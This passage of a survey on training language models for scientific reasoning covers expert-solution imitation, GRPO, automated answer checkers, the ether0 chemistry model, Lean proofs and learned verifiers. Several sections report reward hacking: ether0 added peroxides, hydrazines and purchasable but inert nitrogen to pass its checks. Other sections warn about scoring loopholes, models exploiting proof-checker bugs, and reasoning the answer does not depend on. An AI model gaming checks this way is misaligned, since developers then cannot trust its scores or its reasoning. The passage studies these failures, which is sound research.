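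| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The tie rewards are those that worked best in one of the mathematics experiments. With a reward of 0.55 for a tie, the critic should choose between the answers only when its confidence is above 55%. Without the tie option, once the policy matched the expert, the critic could only guess, and the policy's reward would be random. The critic also trains on answers from earlier in training so that it can still detect old mistakes.

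Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four integers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems.

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| Imitation of expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Imitation with added explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% |
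| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% |

RARO did much better than imitation on both tasks and came close to training with a verifier on Countdown. The method is meant for subjects without a verifier, but the only evidence from such subjects is on poetry. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poems to the experts' in 25.0% of comparisons when the model was trained with RARO and in 5.9% when it was trained by imitation.

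On mathematics problems, the critic may be learning to check whether the two answers agree. When the critic had to judge one answer at a time, a smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. RARO also rewards the critic for picking the expert's answer even when that answer is wrong. A policy trained this way learns to give answers that look like an expert's, and they are correct only as often as the expert's are.

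Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. A critic trained only to tell expert traces from the model's could succeed by recognising their styles. To prevent this, the researchers label the model's traces as good when their final answers match the expert's, and they insert errors into some expert traces and label these as bad. If D is the critic's probability that a token belongs to good reasoning, the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D).

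The method beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and test, and both exceptions involved Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, where people had written the expert solutions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy with the method and 70.1% with imitation. Scoring only the end of the trace usually worked best. A critic that scored every token lowered Qwen's GSM8K accuracy to 38.4%, so detailed feedback was harder to use in training.

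The critic was also useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues report that using it to choose among a model's attempts raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points, and that it located errors in reasoning with up to 86.1% accuracy. The method needs no separate verifier, but it counts a model's trace as good when the final answer matches the expert's, so the expert's answers largely serve the same purpose.

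### Reconstructing the reasons for an action

Some experts leave no written reasoning. A program that plays poker almost perfectly, for example, outputs only how often to fold, call or raise. In *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a language model reconstructs possible reasons for such actions and learns from the ones that help it.

The researchers give the model a situation and a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". The model writes eight explanations of why this strategy is best. Each explanation z gets a score for how much it raises the model's own probability of the expert's action y in situation x:

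$$\Delta(z)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is similar to the reward in RLP, but the target is an expert's action instead of the next token. LeAct keeps up to two explanations with the highest positive scores and fine-tunes the model to write the explanation followed by the expert's strategy. It repeats the cycle up to three times.

Yang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the student. In Flop Hold'em, a poker game with about a billion situations, they measured how far the model's strategy was from the expert program's in situations it hadn't seen in training. The average divergence was 0.0019 for LeAct, 0.0053 for a method that trained on the model's own best attempts, and 0.0145 for direct imitation without explanations. The LeAct model also beat the other two in play. In a simpler poker game with card ranks the model had never seen, LeAct's divergence was about a third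 of the other methods', but still far higher than on familiar cards.

Explanations with high scores worked better than explanations picked at random. Yang and colleagues also checked whether high scores came from copying the expert's exact probabilities into the explanation, and found that explanations without these numbers scored higher on average. But a high score means only that the explanation helps the model predict the action, which a false explanation could also do.

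LeAct also did best on a simulated task in which a robot stacks cubes. For that task, the researchers replaced the scoring formula with a simpler check of whether the actions matched, so the result doesn't test the formula. In every experiment, the model first trained on reasoning by a stronger language model, so the experiments don't yet show that LeAct can work from expert actions alone. Yang and colleagues suggest protein structure predictors and proof checkers as future experts, but they didn't test LeAct on any scientific task.

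### The cost and supply of expert solutions

Mendes and colleagues say that a new expert solution could cost upwards of $1,000, citing a 2025 *Scientific American* article about mathematicians who met to try to outsmart an AI system. This is a rough figure for very hard problems. At $1,000 each, the 338,000 solution traces used to train SU-01 would have cost $338 million, so it isn't surprising that developers usually have models write them. Mendes and colleagues used solutions that people had already published.

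The supply also differs greatly between fields. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a survey by Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), counts published resources for building reasoning models in 28 disciplines. A discipline gets 0 points if no work has introduced a training dataset for it, 1 point for one to three such works, 2 points for four to six and 3 points for more. The survey scores training methods the same way and averages the two scores to get the discipline's development score.

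| Group of disciplines | Development score, all resources | Development score, public resources only |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| Life sciences | 2.17 | 1.89 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 1.94 | 1.50 |

Mathematics and computer science score near the top, while the survey found no dedicated reasoning models for archaeology and history. The gaps between fields are probably wider than the scores suggest, because a field with seven datasets gets the same 3 points as one with 700. The scores also cover all kinds of training data, so they don't show how many fields have examples of step-by-step reasoning.

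Worked solutions hardly exist for research itself, because papers leave out most failed attempts. Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026), in *COGTRL*, wanted to train models on the thinking behind scientific methods and knew of no dataset that contained it. They considered human-written reasoning traces too laborious to collect at scale, so they had GPT-4o generate the traces.

The researchers began with 4,990 papers, mostly in physics, computer science and mathematics, with only 185 in biology. Language models extracted each paper's goal, constraints and method. GPT-4o then received all three and wrote three versions of the reasoning that might lead to each step. Three models, including GPT-4o itself, scored the versions, and the researchers kept the best one.

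GPT-4o already had the method when it wrote the reasons for it, the same situation that produces rationalization shortcuts in DAIL. If a chemist chose a solvent because a bottle of it was on the shelf, GPT-4o would probably still give a chemical reason, and a model trained on this data would learn that reason as an example of scientific thinking. Kumbhar and colleagues had people compare a sample of the extracted goals, constraints and methods with the original papers, but nobody could check the reasoning this way because the papers don't contain it.

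The generated traces were only a starting point. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model proposed its own reasoning and research steps, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored both. Kumbhar and colleagues tested the models on goals from 50 papers in AI and 50 in materials science, which was not one of the training fields. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the proposed methods. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column shows its average on six general tests of mathematics, science, coding and knowledge.

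| Training | Methods in AI | Methods in materials science | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 42.5 | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuning without traces | 42.4 | 45.8 | 13.1% |
| Fine-tuning with traces | 45.8 | 47.4 | 10.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without traces | 48.5 | 50.4 | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with traces (CoGTRL) | 52.6 | 55.6 | 21.4% |

Fine-tuning on the traces improved the proposed methods but seriously damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 40.2% to 6.3%, then rose to 38.4% after reinforcement learning. A second small model, from the Qwen family, also lost much of its general ability in fine-tuning and then recovered it.

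Four graduate students in chemistry and computer science compared the methods without knowing which model had written them. They preferred CoGTRL's in 71% of comparisons, praising their completeness and clear causal structure. The experiment shows that reasons invented after the fact can help a model write more convincing research plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unknown whether they would work.

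### Missing knowledge and weak reasoning

A model can fail a science question because it doesn't know a fact or because it can't work out what follows from the facts it knows. Worked solutions might help with either. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes by giving models the relevant facts.

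Li and colleagues first have one model solve a problem. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts short factual statements, which they call knowledge ingredients, from the reasoning trace, and a second model receives these along with the question. One of their examples asks about heating 49 grams of potassium chlorate. The ingredients might include the reaction, 2KClO₃ → 2KCl + 3O₂, and the mass of one mole of KClO₃, 122.5 grams. The second model still has to work out that 49 grams is 0.4 moles and that the reaction therefore releases 0.6 moles of oxygen.

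Ordinary models given the right facts could outperform, by 10% or more, versions of themselves that were trained on reasoning traces but given no facts. Lack of the right facts was therefore a major obstacle. When both versions received the same facts from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning-trained versions did better, so weak reasoning was also an obstacle.

Facts taken from a reasoning-trained model's traces also helped the original model, even when it already knew them. This suggests that training on traces helps a model recall relevant facts. It also makes knowledge harder to separate from reasoning, because choosing the right facts is part of solving a problem. For example, a student given only the two facts about potassium chlorate learns which reaction to consider as well as how it proceeds.

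Li and colleagues also compared reasoning traces by fine-tuning two models on traces in mathematics, in science and engineering, or in both. They tested the models on 15,567 questions from ten existing science tests, including a harder subset of 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little reasoning and right with more.

| Training traces | Qwen2.5, all questions | Qwen2.5, hard subset | Llama-3.1, all questions | Llama-3.1, hard subset |
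|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 14.0% | 31.3% | 11.7% |
| Science and engineering | 40.5% | 16.1% | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| Mathematics | 42.0% | 18.2% | 35.5% | 17.0% |
| Both | 42.8% | 21.1% | 38.6% | 16.5% |

Mathematics traces helped with science questions at least as much as science traces did. Since they contain few scientific facts, their value must have come mostly from showing how to work through a problem. Fields with few worked solutions of their own could therefore use those from mathematics, which has plenty. But mathematics traces can't teach a model the facts it lacks about a reaction or a protein, and even with both kinds of traces, the models got about four in five of the hard questions wrong.

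## Rewards for answers that a machine can check

A reference answer takes much less work to write than a worked solution, and it is enough for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own reasoning and a program checks only the final answer. Developers have used this method most in mathematics and programming. The checks are harder to write in the sciences, and in any field a model can reach a correct answer through poor reasoning.

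### One round of training

In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at one problem, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the problem of the ball that falls 20 metres. A program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in 2.0 seconds and 0 to the rest. If r_i is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

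$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

With two correct attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the other six. Apart from its sign, the formula in Xu and Zhang (2026), *Who Teaches Which Token?*, is

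$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and training maximises it. G is the number of attempts and |y_i| is the number of tokens in attempt i. The ratio ρ compares a token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The "clip" function limits how far one update can go. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, a token in a correct attempt that started at a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once it reaches 0.12. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

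Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt includes a false remark that didn't affect the answer, training makes that remark more likely. It also makes a good first step less likely when the attempt fails. Over many attempts, steps that usually lead to correct answers should still become more likely. Marking each step separately would give more precise feedback but take more resources.

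A correct attempt counts for more when successes are rare. If only one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Developers can use expert solutions for problems this hard, or choose problems that the model solves some of the time.

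The calculation also works with partial credit. Xu and Zhang scored each answer with a rubric that gave rewards between 0 and 1. Training with GRPO on these rewards raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.5% on SciBench, a set of university science problems, and from 57.8% to 61.2% on ChemBench, a chemistry test.

### How programs check scientific answers

A numerical check needs a tolerance, because 2.0 and 2.02 seconds can both be right. In the falling-ball problem, the reference answer is √(40/9.8), or 2.0203 seconds. Rounding g to 10 gives 2.0000, which is 1.005% too low. The faulty method of dividing 20 by 9.8 gives 2.0408, which is 1.015% too high. A 1% tolerance rejects both answers, and a 2% tolerance accepts both. The tolerance should usually be a percentage, since a fixed margin of 0.01 metres would accept zero as the wavelength of green light.

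The program also has to convert units before it compares numbers. If the correct answer is 2.02 seconds, a program that compares only the numbers rejects "2,020 milliseconds" and accepts "2.02 metres".

For formulas, a program has to recognise different ways of writing the same expression. The ball's falling time is √(2h/g), but √(2gh)/g is equally correct. A computer algebra system can subtract one formula from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. Without the assumption that g is positive, it may fail to do so and reject a correct answer. The program can instead substitute random numbers into both formulas and compare the results. If all the numbers are positive, this check treats √(x²) and x as the same, which is wrong when x can be negative.

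Chemists can write molecules as text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol is "CCO" or "OCC", depending on which end comes first, so a program can convert the answer and the reference to one standard form before checking that they match exactly. An exact match is too strict when the question doesn't determine a single molecule, so some checks accept any structure that is similar enough to the reference. They divide the number of small structural features that the two molecules share by the number that occur in either. With a threshold of 0.7, a molecule that shares 35 of 50 features passes, even if it is a different compound.

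When the answer is a program, the check runs it on test cases. A program can pass by handling only those cases or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. AlphaEvolve is a system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns AlphaEvolve users about floating-point edge cases and leaked test data. It also warns that a penalty can be too small. A design that breaks the rules and scores 100, minus a penalty of 5, still beats a valid design that scores 90. The guide recommends a much larger penalty in such cases and a final test on data the system has not used.

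Errors in the check affect training. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, but the program rejects one because it gives the time in milliseconds. The accepted attempt gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as a wrong answer. If such rejections are random, they mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances can do more damage, because if the model finds a loophole by chance, training makes it use the loophole more often.

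### A chemistry model trained on checked answers

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, used this kind of training to build ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes 640,730 problems in 375 tasks. Multiple-choice tasks account for 364 of the 375 but only about 2.5% of the problems. In most of the others, the model has to write a molecule or a reaction.

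| Task | Problems | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Change a molecule to make it more or less soluble | 115,977 | A trained model predicts solubility, and code checks other constraints |
| Write the structure for a systematic chemical name | 74,994 | Code compares it with the reference |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula and chemical groups | 74,562 | Code counts atoms and finds the groups |
| Work out the structure of a natural compound | 74,164 | Similarity of at least 0.7 to the known structure |
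| Propose a reaction that makes a given molecule | 67,252 | Code looks up the ingredients in catalogues, and a trained model predicts the product |
| Predict the main product of a reaction | 61,205 | Exact match with the recorded product |

The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and passed the check, and 0 otherwise. One group of tasks gave half credit for a molecule that had the right formula but missed other requirements.

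The model passed early versions of these checks with chemically poor answers. It added peroxides (pairs of linked oxygen atoms, often unstable) to reach the required number of oxygens, and hydrazines (pairs of linked nitrogens) to increase solubility. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, said the model also added nitrogen gas to reactions. The gas is for sale but took no part in the reactions, so the model presumably added it to satisfy a rule about purchasable ingredients. White eventually built a huge catalogue of purchasable compounds to close this loophole.

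For proposed molecules, Narayanan and colleagues added a plausibility check. It accepts a molecule only if each of its rings, and each atom with its surroundings up to two bonds away, also occurs in molecules from their source data. This cautious rule would reject a sound molecule with a new type of ring. Even with this check, the model used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but undesirable in drugs. In the last 50 steps of training, the researchers gave a bonus to correct answers without such groups.

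Training had four stages. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on 14,021 shortened reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They kept traces with wrong answers because R1 succeeded less than 1% of the time on many tasks. Next, they used GRPO to train seven specialist models on different groups of tasks. They then fine-tuned a single model on 186,010 of the specialists' correct responses and the original traces. Finally, they trained this model with GRPO on all the tasks for four days on 384 chips.

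In some batches, as many as 90% of the groups had identical rewards, so most of the computation taught the model nothing. The researchers therefore kept a list of problems on which recent attempts had received different rewards, and drew part of each batch from it. In a test on reaction prediction, more than 40% of groups had differing rewards with this list, compared with nearly 20% without it.

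On held-out problems, ether0 scored higher than general models such as Claude and o1, and higher than other chemistry models, on every kind of task that required a written molecule or reaction. On the multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. In reaction prediction it reached 70% after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, scored 64.1% on the same test, and never exceeded 30% when retrained on ether0's smaller data set. However, ether0 was built on a language model already trained on a large amount of chemistry text, an advantage the retrained program did not have.

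The ether0 model also beat four human experts on the design tasks. Three had doctorates in organic chemistry or chemical engineering, and the fourth was a doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. Each answered 200 questions at $10 per question. They could draw molecules on a computer but could not search the internet or chemical databases. The researchers excluded questions that the experts considered impossible without tools. The comparison therefore shows that, on the kinds of problem it trained on, ether0 is better than chemists working from memory. Chemists with their usual software might do much better, especially at counting atoms or converting names to structures.

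Narayanan and colleagues call the problems experimentally grounded because chemists have made nearly all the molecules in them. But the checks on two of the tasks rely on predictions. A molecule counts as more soluble if a trained model predicts that it is, and a proposed synthesis counts as correct if the Molecular Transformer predicts that it gives the right product. The Molecular Transformer was wrong on more than a third of the reaction-prediction test, although it may be more accurate on the syntheses. High scores on these two tasks show agreement with the predictors, and only laboratory tests could show how often ether0's answers work.

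The model is weak outside its training tasks. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) write in the announcement *ether0* that it does poorly on ChemBench, struggles to recall common names of compounds and can't hold a conversation. Its reasoning also became stranger during training. It invented the word "reductamol" at about step 50 and used it often afterward. When the researchers filtered out traces containing Arabic characters, the model started using Cyrillic ones. The reward didn't discourage this, because the answers could still be correct.

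### Formal proofs

Formal proof gives mathematics a much stricter check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, a program has verified every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small part of it, the kernel, accepts or rejects each one. Using the kernel to assign rewards requires only the statement to be proved. The kernel accepts any valid argument, however unusual, and a correct final number reached by luck earns no reward. A formal derivation of the ball's falling time could not include the division of 20 by 9.8, because nothing in the laws of motion justifies that step.

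In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Dozens of people compiled the proof and several independent checkers accepted it, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One checker took less than half an hour (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

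The community used several proof checkers because any one of them could contain a mistake. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in these checkers during 2026, including in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do this without being told to. He built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

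Making sure that the formal statement matches what its author meant is harder. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. As a training problem, the statement would be useless but harmless, because every attempt to prove it would fail. A statement that is too easy is worse. If its author accidentally assumed something impossible, such as a natural number below 0, a short proof would earn the full reward and establish nothing of interest.

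Mismatches also occur in published work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed it did.

Most of empirical science has no such checker, because its claims don't follow from axioms. Lean can verify that a pendulum's period is 2π√(l/g) if the swing is small and there is no friction, but someone has to take measurements to find out whether a particular pendulum meets those conditions, or whether a drug dissolves in water.

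Narayanan and colleagues argue that science still suits this kind of training because measuring a molecule's solubility is often much easier than designing a molecule with a desired solubility. But training needs many checks. The last stage of ether0's training had 434 steps, each with four attempts at 768 problems, or about 1.3 million attempts in total. No laboratory could make and measure that many new molecules in four days. Developers therefore use recorded answers or predictive models in training, and mostly use laboratory results as slower feedback on far fewer answers.

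### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A proof checker examines the whole argument, while the other checks examine only the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how rewarding only the answer affects the reasoning. They trained models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and problems. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, which had not previously been trained this way.

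They measured two properties. The first, causal importance, is the extent to which the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning:

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here p_k is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when p_k and p_T are equal. If the answer's probability is 0.9 before the reasoning starts and stays there, the score is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, the score is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

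The second property, sufficiency, is whether another reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Training made the models more accurate but often made the reasoning worse by these measures. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17. For instance, when asked to rotate and crop a grid of numbers, the trained model might write only a general plan, without the intermediate grids, and then give the right answer.

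One explanation is that the model had learned to solve these tasks without writing reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained it again with instructions to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate. Written reasoning therefore helped on some tasks and was apparently unnecessary on others, although all the tasks used the same kind of reward.

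Two remedies worked. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from o3-mini, without the final answers, and then trained it on rewards as before.

| Traces used first | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
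| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without traces to 50–63% with larger sets. The other remedy, which needs no expert traces, adds either the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer. Both scores generally improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version of the score that removes any restatement of the question, and the improvement remained.

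Neither score measures whether the reasoning is correct. An attempt that divides 20 by 9.8 could score high on both, because the answer depends on the division and a reader can repeat it. Sufficiency can also be high when steps are missing. The experiments used small models and mostly puzzles, so the proportions may differ for large models in science. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the text before a correct answer explains how the model reached it.

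### New ability or more reliable ability

A model can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, so this training can only start from correct answers that the model already gives occasionally. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the training adds little beyond what the base model can already do. They found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, could add reasoning patterns from a stronger model.

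Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second. In the AIME results from Mendes and colleagues, reinforcement learning similarly raised pass@1 and lowered pass@128.

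Pass@k with many attempts can exaggerate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues also looked at how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base model, and guessing can't explain that part of their evidence.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when training follows a curriculum (a planned sequence of problems). This could plausibly work because a model that never solves a hard problem may learn a useful step on easier ones, and then succeed often enough on the hard problem to learn from it. The base model might have had almost no chance of producing the full solution.

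The ether0 team offers its results as evidence of new ability. The model had seen no worked examples of one task, and its accuracy on that task stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps. The model then got a few answers right by chance and began to improve. The paper reports a similar experiment on proposing reactions, a task for which the team later used 384 attempts per step, or 38,400 per 100 steps.

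These results fit both positions. If every reward was zero until the first success, the model had hardly changed by then. The starting model must therefore have been able to produce a correct answer, perhaps with a chance of a few in 100,000, and in that sense Yue and colleagues would be right. But a model that succeeds so rarely has no practical use, and after training the model succeeded regularly. How much of this counts as new ability depends on how many attempts a user can make and check.

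Post-training has also grown since Yue and colleagues did their experiments, and at Cursor it has exceeded the scale of pretraining. Longer training gives a model more chances to build on rare successes, but it can also narrow the model's range of solutions further, so results from early 2025 don't show which effect is larger in current models.

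## Expert marks on proofs and single steps

If each step of a derivation has an independent 98% chance of being right, a ten-step derivation has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of having no errors. Checking the final answer catches many of the flawed derivations but doesn't show which step failed. Experts can find that step, but they can't read the million or more attempts a model may make in training. Developers therefore have experts mark a sample and train a second model, the verifier, to predict the marks. They use its predictions to pick the best of several new attempts or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

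### One flawed derivation

Someone throws a stone straight up at 20 metres per second, and gravity slows it by 10 metres per second every second. Asked how high it rises, a model might write:

1. The stone loses 10 metres per second every second, so it reaches its highest point after 20/10 = 2 seconds.
2. Its average speed during those 2 seconds is 20 metres per second.
3. It therefore travels 20 × 2 = 40 metres.
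4. This distance covers the way up and the way down, so the stone rises 40/2 = 20 metres.

The answer is right because two errors cancel. Line 2 is wrong because the speed falls steadily from 20 to 0, so it averages 10. Line 4 then halves the distance, which is unjustified because the 2 seconds cover only the way up.

| Check | Result | Information it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Correct | The final number is 20 metres |
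| Step marks | Line 1 right, line 2 wrong | The first error is the average speed |
| Grade for the whole derivation | Perhaps 2 out of 7 | The argument starts well and then fails |

Markers also need a rule for line 3, which multiplies correctly but uses the wrong speed. They can stop reading at line 2, count line 3 as wrong too, or give it credit for following from line 2. Researchers have used all three rules, so step marks from different projects don't always mean the same thing.

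### Marks on single steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 marks on single steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), far more than anyone had before. Hired labellers read solutions to MATH problems by a model based on GPT-4. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise, and they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the final answer but no reference solution. A reference solution might have biased them towards one method. To qualify for the main phase, a labeller had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

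The resulting dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions reached a wrong answer but were scored highly by the version of the verifier in use at the time, so each of these contained at least one error that the verifier had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The trained verifier estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

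For each of 500 held-out MATH problems, the verifier trained on step marks picked one solution from up to 1,860. Its picks had the correct final answer on 78.2% of the problems, better than both a majority vote and a verifier trained only on final answers. The two verifiers were trained on different solutions, but training on step marks also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. In that experiment, the marks came from the large verifier instead of people. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in accuracy between the two kinds of training on school mathematics, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of marks in that study.

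The verifier also helped on recent school-leaving exams in science. Choosing from 100 attempts at each question, it picked a correct answer for 80.0% of chemistry questions and 86.7% of physics questions, compared with 71.7% and 82.2% for a majority vote. The lead was only five chemistry questions and two physics questions, so this is weak evidence that the marks help outside mathematics. All these tests scored only the final answer, so they don't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

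Later projects have tried to make step marks more reliable or cheaper. *OPV* (2025) keeps a label only if all the experts judge the solution correct or at least two of them place an error within the same two-step window. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean instead of human marks. It labels a proof correct if its Lean code compiles and a second model confirms that the written steps match the code.

### Marks on whole proofs

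Judging a proof as a whole takes less work than marking every step. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason.

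Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which makes p about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge missed an error. Two judges can also miss the same subtle error and agree, so the judges' true error rate may be higher.

Dekoninck and colleagues then used GRPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters to give the same verdicts as the judges. On 292 other proofs, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, and to 88.1% with a majority vote over five attempts. GPT-5 scored 89.3% without this training and 90.8% with a majority vote, so it agreed with the judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. The trained model did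 less well on proofs from a different source but still did better than the original model.

Verifiers can also improve a model's output without further training. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs of each problem and chose one itself, judging the proofs separately raised the share of correct choices from 26% to 36%, and comparing them in pairs raised it to 47%. However, three of the four models tested judged their own proofs less accurately than those of other models, so a separate verifier may be a better choice.

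Yes-or-no grading gives a proof with one small gap the same mark as a completely wrong one. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) therefore had five experts with competition experience mark 435 proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The researchers used the marks to compare ways of setting up existing models as graders, not to train a verifier.

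Given only the problem and the proof, o3 marked too generously by an average of 0.9 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 2.6. Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme almost eliminated the bias in o3 and reduced it to 0.7 points in DeepSeek-R1. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that graders were too generous with weak and partly correct proofs. When Ma and colleagues used their best grader to choose one proof out of 16, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for proofs chosen by a right-or-wrong verdict and 4.62 for those chosen by human experts.

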